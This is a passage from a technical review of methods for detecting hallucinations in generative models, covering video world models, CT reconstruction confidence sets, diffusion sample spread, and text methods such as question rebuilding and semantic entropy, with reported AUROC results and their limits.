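They divided each score by the scene's typical motion and tested the scores on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. To measure the true error, they compared the predicted frames with the real ones and subtracted the result of a naive forecast that repeats the last frame. The reconstruction score and the two measures of variation all had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with this measure, so none had a clear advantage.

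In an appendix, they also report how well the scores identify two failures: predictions that barely depend on the actions, and what they call divergent scenes, where the predicted video is no better than repeating the last frame. The figures are AUROC values that combine results by task, so they may not hold for a single output.

| Score | Ignored actions | Divergent scene |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
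| Instability between steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Instability without the motion correction | 0.752 | 0.854 |

Motion alone is a strong predictor. For divergent scenes, it beat the round-trip residual, and the best score improved on motion by only 0.012. The scores improved on motion more for ignored actions, where the residual did best.

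The way Hansen and Wang measure error may explain this. Suppose the predicted video has a mean squared error of 0.01 in each of two scenes. In a busy scene, repeating the last frame might have an error of 0.04, so the model is ahead by 6 decibels. In a nearly still scene, repetition might have an error of 0.005, so the model is behind by 3 decibels and the scene counts as divergent. A scene with little motion is therefore more likely to count as divergent. Dividing a score by a small amount of motion also makes the score larger, so some of the correlation of 0.80 could come from motion rather than from the scores' sensitivity to errors. Comparing scenes with equal motion would show how much the scores contribute.

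The round-trip residual tests the generated frame, not the given data. It resembles combined error in this way, but uses the encoder and decoder instead of the denoiser. It could miss the wrong maze, because a familiar set of walls should change little when decoded and encoded again. Comparing the real input frame, which a user always has, with its reconstruction would reveal the wrong walls immediately.

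Hansen and Wang's results suggest that this error on the given frame would be informative, though they did not test it as a detector. Their encoder and decoder reproduced real frames with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels on ten familiar tasks, but only 17.3 on ten tasks absent from the training data, which is over 100 times as much squared error. The predicted video was also far worse on the new tasks, scoring about 12 decibels lower than repeating the last frame would. After further training on all the kinds of data they had collected for these tasks, the reconstructions reached 37.9 decibels and the predictions scored 4 decibels higher than repetition. However, comparing familiar with unfamiliar tasks is an easy test, and it does not show that the error on the given frame would rank outputs within a task.

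They also used the round-trip residual to decide which new data to collect. The world model simulated several courses of action, and the system carried out the one with the highest residual. Fifty recordings of these actions per new task raised the average performance score to 0.325, compared with 0.228 for recordings of random actions and 0.362 for recordings of an expert. The residual is therefore of some use for finding what the model has yet to learn. They did not repeat this experiment with the other two scores.

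### CT scans outside a confidence set

In *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, Gätzner and Kirschner (2026) use the measurements to build a set of images that contains the true image with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They call any generated image outside the set a hallucination.

A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through an object at each angle. For any candidate image x, physics gives the expected counts, and the counts vary around them according to the Poisson distribution. After t measurements, the candidate's misfit L_t(x) is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that it assigns to the observed counts. This is the counterpart, for photon counts, of the measurement residual. The image belongs to the set if

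L_t(x) ≤ β_t + log(1/δ)

where δ is the allowed failure rate, here 0.05. The threshold β_t comes from predictions. Before each measurement, a model reconstructs the object from the earlier measurements only, and its reconstruction implies a probability for the counts that come next. β_t is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The method thus compares an error on the given entries with a running total of withheld errors.

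For example, suppose a detector counts 9, 11 and 10 photons at three angles, and the model's reconstructions had predicted 12, 10 and 10. The set contains, among candidate objects that would give the same expected count at every angle, those with a count between about 6 and 15.5. If the model had predicted 20 each time, the range would be about 3.5 to 22. Bad predictions make the set larger and less useful, but they don't invalidate it.

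The guarantee follows from dividing the probability that the model's predictions gave to all the counts so far by the probability that the true image gives them. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value remains 1 after every measurement. Since it can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The true image leaves the set only if the ratio reaches 20. The guarantee therefore holds at every point in the scan and for any reconstruction method, provided the model of the scanner and its noise is right.

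Gätzner and Kirschner tested the method on simulated scans of computer chips, fibre composites and lungs, with 100 images of each. The true image fell outside the set in fewer than 5% of scans, as guaranteed. Diffusion models gave the smallest sets. They worked best when the threshold used 16 separate samples rather than their average, because averaging blurs sharp edges and a blurred image predicts the counts poorly.

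To test its sensitivity, they rotated the true images slightly. With bright X-rays on the chip data, the sets built with diffusion models usually excluded a copy rotated by only one degree. Sets built with filtered backprojection, a classical reconstruction method, failed to exclude copies rotated by more than four degrees.

They then applied the test to generated scans. To vary the number of hallucinations, they used a diffusion model trained without measurements and changed how many times it adjusted the image towards the data at each denoising step. The hallucination rate was highest with five adjustments per step, lower with ten, and lowest for a diffusion model trained to use the measurements directly.

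This order follows partly from the definitions, because the adjustments reduce the misfit to the data and the test flags images whose misfit is too large. When compared with the true images, the samples inside the set had clearly higher signal-to-noise ratios than those outside, which is better evidence that the test identified less accurate reconstructions. But an image with a false detail that barely changes the photon counts remains inside the set, and Gätzner and Kirschner acknowledge that accepted images may still contain artifacts. In the terms used for imaging, their test detects intrinsic hallucinations. Kim and colleagues likewise found that planted errors were easier to detect when they contradicted the data than when they fit it.

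Gätzner and Kirschner also compared several ways of giving each pixel a 95% interval. The spread between ten separately trained U-Nets gave the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage, so this method was the most overconfident. This is probably because each U-Net returns one image per scan, so the spread between them leaves out the ambiguity in the data. Intervals from repeated diffusion samples had higher coverage. Pushing the samples apart to the edge of the confidence set raised coverage further and widened the intervals.

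The diffusion samples were also best at ranking pixels by error. Gätzner and Kirschner measured this by removing the most uncertain pixels first and comparing the remaining error with what the best possible order would leave. These tests show how well spread indicates the size and location of errors. The researchers did not compare how well spread and the confidence set detect hallucinated images.

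### Spread often shows where the errors are

Several other imaging studies support using sample spread as a map of error. *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026) compares the spread of diffusion samples with the true error in walnut scans reconstructed from only 20 X-ray projections. The rank correlation was 0.735, and the error grew by about 1.42 for each unit of standard deviation. For a calibrated model with normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the spread was too small by a factor of about 1.8.

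*Diffusion Priors for Plasma Tomography* (2026) reports the same combination for maps of X-ray emission from a plasma. The spread of its DiffRD method closely matched the pattern of the errors but understated their size. Bright areas tend to have larger errors, so the study also tested how well brightness alone predicts error. DiffRD's spread correlated with the error about twice as strongly as the brightness of its maps did, while the spread of an alternative method, RD, predicted error no better than brightness did.

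Without such a control, the difficulty of a scene can produce a strong relation between spread and error. *FixAnything* (2026), a method for cleaning up three-dimensional scenes, measures the spread of each pixel over five seeds. The signal-to-noise ratio was 25.7 decibels in the most certain quarter of the pixels and 14.4 in the least certain, so the squared error was about 13 times as large in the least certain quarter. But the certain areas were mostly sky and ground, and the uncertain ones were places such as buildings, so a user could have guessed much of this from the picture.

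Ensemble spread can work in a similar way. In *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), which removes grainy noise from ultrasound images, the variance between five models was larger for images with larger errors. The study interprets large errors with little variance as systematic failures rather than uncertainty. That distinction is useful to researchers who have the true images, but a doctor without them would see only the low variance and couldn't measure the error.

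*Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) advises reading sample spread together with the measurement residual and the quality of the reconstruction. Across 20 samples, its method's outputs varied less than those of three other diffusion methods in all five test settings. This could mean that the data left little uncertainty about the image, or that the sampler explored too few of the possible images. A wide spread can come from an unstable sampler.

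A model can also learn to estimate its own confidence, but the estimate may be only weakly related to the error. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), a video model for robots gave low confidence to a carrot that appeared out of nowhere in the robot's grip. Over the whole test, however, the correlation between confidence and video error was −0.130. This was statistically significant, but a linear relation that weak explains less than 2% of the variation in error.

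### Mistakes that every sample repeats

In *The Detectability Gap*, Pranav Darshan and colleagues compare disagreement between samples with signals from the denoising process in language models. They asked four models each factual question three times, changing only the seed. They then divided the questions that a model never answered correctly into those where at least two of the three wrong answers agreed and those where all three differed. As an example of the first group, one model said all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the correct answer is football.

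When all the wrong answers differed, disagreement separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. When the wrong answers agreed, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55. Much of this difference arises because the groups were defined by agreement. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups but measured disagreement in two other ways, by comparing the words and the meanings of the full responses. The AUROC was still 0.08 to 0.29 lower when the wrong answers agreed.

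These errors made up between 59% and 77% of the hallucinated cases for three of the models, and between 16% and 30% for the fourth, Dream. The question alone doesn't determine whether an error repeats. On 181 of the 347 questions that both Dream and LLaDA, another diffusion model, got wrong, LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream's answers varied.

The detector trained on single denoising trajectories still did better than chance on the repeated errors, which are the hard group. A trajectory can therefore contain information that is missing from the final answers. However, the detector was trained on labelled examples, which gave it an advantage over a plain measure of disagreement.

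### Why the results differ

These studies disagree mostly because they count different things as errors. An output that breaks a rule can stay perfectly stable during denoising, so trajectory spread may miss the error, while a denoiser that has learned the rule can detect it. In predicted video, an unfamiliar scene can disturb the reconstruction, the denoising steps and the agreement between seeds, so all three scores rise together. In tomography, an image that contradicts the measurements has a higher residual by definition. If several images fit the measurements, a good sampler's outputs vary most where those images differ, so the spread shows where the average image is likely to be wrong. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, its samples vary too little to reveal the mistake.

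The way researchers compute a score also matters. The two studies in which instability between denoising steps worked well, one on clusters and one on video, tracked the predicted clean value late in generation, while the time-series study did not.

None of these studies compares how well error on the given entries and sample or ensemble spread detect the same hallucinations. The time-series study tests prompt error only against trajectory spread and combined error, and the world-model study tests a residual on generated frames. The tomography study uses the given data to detect hallucinations but tests spread on a different task.

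| Study | Scores | Error measured | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wichitwechkarn and colleagues | Prompt error, combined error, three trajectory spreads | Violation of an exact rule | Combined error sensitive, prompt error inconsistent, trajectory spreads insensitive | The size of the advantage, the value of sample or ensemble spread, or performance on inexact rules |
| Hansen and Wang | Round-trip residual, instability between steps, variance between seeds | Error of predicted video, compared with repeating the last frame | Rank correlation of about 0.80 in size for all three | How much the scores add to motion, or how well the error on the given frame would work |
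| Gätzner and Kirschner | Misfit to the measurements; intervals from several kinds of spread | Contradiction of the measurements; coverage of the true pixels | Images outside the set less accurate; U-Net ensemble narrowest, with lowest coverage | False details that fit the measurements |
| *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* | Sample spread | Absolute error in the image | Rank correlation of 0.735 | Whether a reconstruction score would do better |
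| *The Detectability Gap* | Disagreement between seeds, signals from one denoising process | Wrong answers to factual questions | Disagreement weak on repeated errors; denoising signals detect some of them | The value of any reconstruction score |

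## Text: rebuilding the question from the answer

A language model's answer contains no list of numbers to compare with the question, so the error on the given entries needs a substitute. One option is to work backwards. A model receives only the answer and guesses the question, and the score is the distance between the guess and the original. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, describe an early version of this check:

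1. Show a language model a few example questions with their answers, followed by the new question. The model generates an answer.
2. Reverse the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and put the new answer at the end. The same model or another one continues the pattern by generating a question.
3. Repeat the second step five times, with a little more randomness each time.
4. Convert the original and rebuilt questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and average their similarity.

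similarity = (1/K) · Σₖ cos(v(Q), v(Qₖ))

Here Q is the original question, Qₖ is one of the K rebuilt questions, v is the embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The method flags the answer as a hallucination if the average is below 0.91. Yehuda and colleagues chose this threshold using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from another dataset.

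Suppose a user asks who acted in the 2009 film Inglourious Basterds, and the model names Robin Williams, Kirsten Dunst and Bonnie Hunt. Those three appeared in Jumanji, so the rebuilt questions would probably ask about Jumanji and the similarity would fall. If the model instead lists the real cast plus one actor who was not in the film, the rebuilt questions would still ask about Inglourious Basterds, and the method would miss the error. Yehuda and colleagues report misses of this kind.

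A wrong answer can also lead back to the right question. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "The capital is Sydney", that answer will probably lead it back to a question about Australia. Yehuda and colleagues call this "hallucinating back and forth".

### How far the likeness to numerical data goes

For both text and numbers, the check compares what the user supplied with what the output implies. It cannot detect the false actor when the rebuilt question stays the same, just as it cannot detect an error in the null space of a scan, which leaves the measurements unchanged.

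The analogy with imaging is weaker for correct answers. In imaging, the true object always reproduces the measured data, apart from noise, but a correct answer in text often does not reproduce its question, because many questions share an answer. For example, "football" correctly answers which sport Masahito Noto plays, but it also fits thousands of other people, so the rebuilt question will almost certainly name someone else. A bad score is therefore weaker evidence of an error in text than in a scan, especially when the answer is a single word or a date.

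The forward operator is also less reliable here because it is a language model, which makes mistakes of its own, whereas a scanner's operator comes from physics. For GPT-3's answers to the questions about films, the AUROC was 0.817 when GPT-3 also rebuilt the questions and 0.751 when the smaller Llama-2 7B rebuilt them. The answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the rebuilding.

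Finally, the score is uninformative when the answer repeats the question. A model can rebuild the question from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" whatever city the answer names, just as a sampler can get zero error by pasting the given values into its output. The example answers in *InterrogateLLM* avoid this by leaving out the country or the title, as in "The capital is Canberra". Ordinary chatbot answers often repeat the question, so a user would have to remove the repetition before computing the score.

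### Films, books and capital cities

Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on questions about the casts of 3,000 films, who wrote 3,000 books and when they were published, and the capitals of 181 countries. GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama-2 answered the questions. On films, GPT-3 hallucinated in 37% of cases and Llama-2 7B in 87%.

The main competitor was SelfCheckGPT, which samples several more answers to the same question and has a language model judge whether they support the first one. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

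| Questions and answering model | Same model rebuilds | All three models rebuild | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| Films, Llama-2 7B | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Films, Llama-2 13B | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Books, GPT-3 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Books, Llama-2 7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Books, Llama-2 13B | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

Rebuilding with all three models beat SelfCheckGPT in every row, but it had the benefit of the extra models and 15 rebuilt questions. When only the answering model rebuilt the questions, the method led by at most 0.035 and scored below SelfCheckGPT in one row. For the Llama answers, much of rebuilding's advantage therefore seems to come from using several models. However, GPT-3 did the judging for SelfCheckGPT throughout, which may have helped SelfCheckGPT with those answers.

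The results on capitals are little evidence that rebuilding the question helps. For Llama-2 7B, comparing the answer's embedding directly with the question's had an AUROC of 0.950, and rebuilding the question with three models had 0.951. The direct comparison did much worse on films and books, so rebuilding did help there.

Yehuda and colleagues labelled each film by dividing the number of names in both the model's list and the true cast by the number in either, and counted anything below 80% as a hallucination. For a cast of 12, a list of all 12 plus three false names scores 12/15, or 80%, and counts as sound. A list of nine real actors scores 75% and counts as a hallucination, although every name is correct. This method therefore misses some of the false names that rebuilding is likely to miss, and it treats omissions as hallucinations.

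### Semantic entropy

The main uncertainty measure for text is semantic entropy. It does for answers what sample spread does for numbers, but it has to ignore differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The score is

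semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum covers all the groups. If the model's word probabilities are available, P(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers in the group, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. Otherwise, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model is asked three times what the drug sotorasib targets, and it answers "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 2/3, and the third forms another with probability 1/3. The semantic entropy is 0.64. It would be 0 if all three answers agreed and 1.10 if all three differed in meaning. An entropy based on exact wording would be 1.10, because no two answers are worded identically.

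Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. But the grouping can fail. When they asked a model when BSkyB had launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the method treated this as disagreement.

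Semantic entropy can detect errors that rebuilding the question would probably miss. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B what the stard10 protein does, its answers described several different functions, so the entropy was high. But each answer named the protein and described a function, which is enough to rebuild the question.

Reconstruction can also be combined with a measure of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then scored the claim by how much the answers disagreed. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

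### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared question rebuilding with semantic entropy on eight models and seven benchmarks. Rebuilding had the higher average AUROC for every model, but only by 0.005 to 0.022. Across all the tests, rebuilding averaged about 0.715 and semantic entropy about 0.702.

The gap was largest on programming problems (0.694 versus 0.657) and only about 0.005 on trivia and on questions about a conversation. A likely reason is that a program contains more information about its task than a short answer does about its question. Both methods did much worse than Deng and colleagues' own detector, which averaged 0.79 to 0.83. That detector uses a model's internal activity and is trained on labelled answers from other models.

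Results for semantic entropy alone vary widely. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), its AUROC averaged 0.826 on trivia and 0.702 on medical questions. For GPT-4o, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports values between 0.67 and 0.85 on six sets of short answers and code. The probability of a single answer, which takes much less compute, did better on four of the six sets.

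A simple count of shared words can perform about as well as semantic entropy. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on 200 trivia questions each. For one model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691 and word overlap between the sampled answers had 0.836. For the other, semantic entropy had 0.892 and word overlap had 0.873. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither method was clearly better.

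*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values of only 0.48 to 0.62 on seven datasets for the more recent GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group in 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases, which made the entropy zero.

The grouping probably caused some of these failures. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and an embedding may hardly change when a single digit changes. On handwritten cheques, semantic entropy was no better than guessing, at 0.500. A version that measures degrees of similarity instead of forming groups reached 0.774, so the sampled answers must have differed in ways the grouping did not capture.

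A model's answers can also disagree because more than one is correct. One of their questions asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all of these has high semantic entropy without making a mistake, just as a time-series model can return several valid pairs for the same sum.

Semantic entropy can also miss errors in long answers, because a model generates each new claim from the text it has already written. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied runs of consecutive false claims in answers from four Qwen3 models, comparing the first claim in each run with those that followed. The later claims were nearly four times as common, but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A user who checked only the highest-entropy claims would tend to find the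 first error in a run and miss the rest.

### The same wrong answer every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change with the random seed. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on four models and two sets of questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. As in *The Detectability Gap*, much of the difference follows from how the errors were defined.

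They found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Rebuilding the question from the answer can catch some hallucinations that a model repeats across samples. If a model lists the cast of Jumanji every time someone asks about Inglourious Basterds, the samples agree, but the rebuilt question doesn't match the original. Yehuda and colleagues saw many hallucinations where SelfCheckGPT's samples repeated the same mistake.

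But a model that always gives Sydney as Australia's capital passes both tests. Its semantic entropy is zero, and the right question can be rebuilt from its answer. Having a second model rebuild the question would hardly help, because even a model that would have answered Canberra would connect Sydney with Australia.

Asking the second model the original question is more promising. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

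*CCQA* (2025) describes a way to choose between several solutions from a small language model. If most of them agree, the method accepts the majority answer. Otherwise, it rebuilds the question from each solution and picks the solution whose question is closest to the original. Checking for agreement first saves computation, but if most of the solutions give the same wrong answer, the method accepts it without rebuilding the question.

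### Tables and documents

When a model writes from a table, the given data are again separate items that one can check individually. In the basketball example from Ji and colleagues, the table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. Suppose the model writes that Houston, at 18–4, has won six of its last seven games. Another model can rebuild the table from this sentence, and the user can compare the two tables cell by cell. The team and the wins match, but the losses do not. The text's coverage, the share of source items it reports correctly, is two thirds.

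The claim of six wins in seven games does not affect this score, because the original table has no cell for it. Finding such additions requires looking for each of the text's claims in the table.

| Fault in the text | Rebuild the table and compare it with the source | Look for each claim in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the losses | Detected, as an empty cell | Missed |
| Gives 4 losses instead of 5 | Detected | Detected |
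| Adds six wins in seven games | Missed | Detected, as unsupported |

A score that measures how well the text reproduces its source can therefore detect omissions and intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, but not extrinsic hallucinations, which add claims the source does not support. Omissions have no counterpart in the time-series work, where the model always returns a value for every given entry. They are not false statements, and a summary is supposed to leave things out, so it makes sense to count empty cells separately from wrong ones. Looking for each claim in the source can show that the table does not mention a winning run, but not whether the run happened.

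*CycleChart* (2025) applies a similar round trip to charts. A model generates a chart from data and then reads the chart back into data. *CycleChart* compares the recovered data with the original, instead of comparing pixels, and uses the result to train the model, not to score hallucinations.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on summaries of news articles and on answers based on retrieved passages, using four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 on the answers and 0.52 to 0.56 on the summaries. A version of SelfCheckGPT that tests whether other samples support or contradict the output did better, with 0.61 to 0.71 on the answers and 0.59 to 0.70 on the summaries.

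Both methods compare the outputs only with one another. If every sample misreports a sentence in the same way, the samples will agree and the methods will miss the error, which a comparison with the document would reveal. The benchmark did not test a method that rebuilds the source. It also labels whole responses, so its results do not show whether a detector is better at finding contradictions or unsupported additions.
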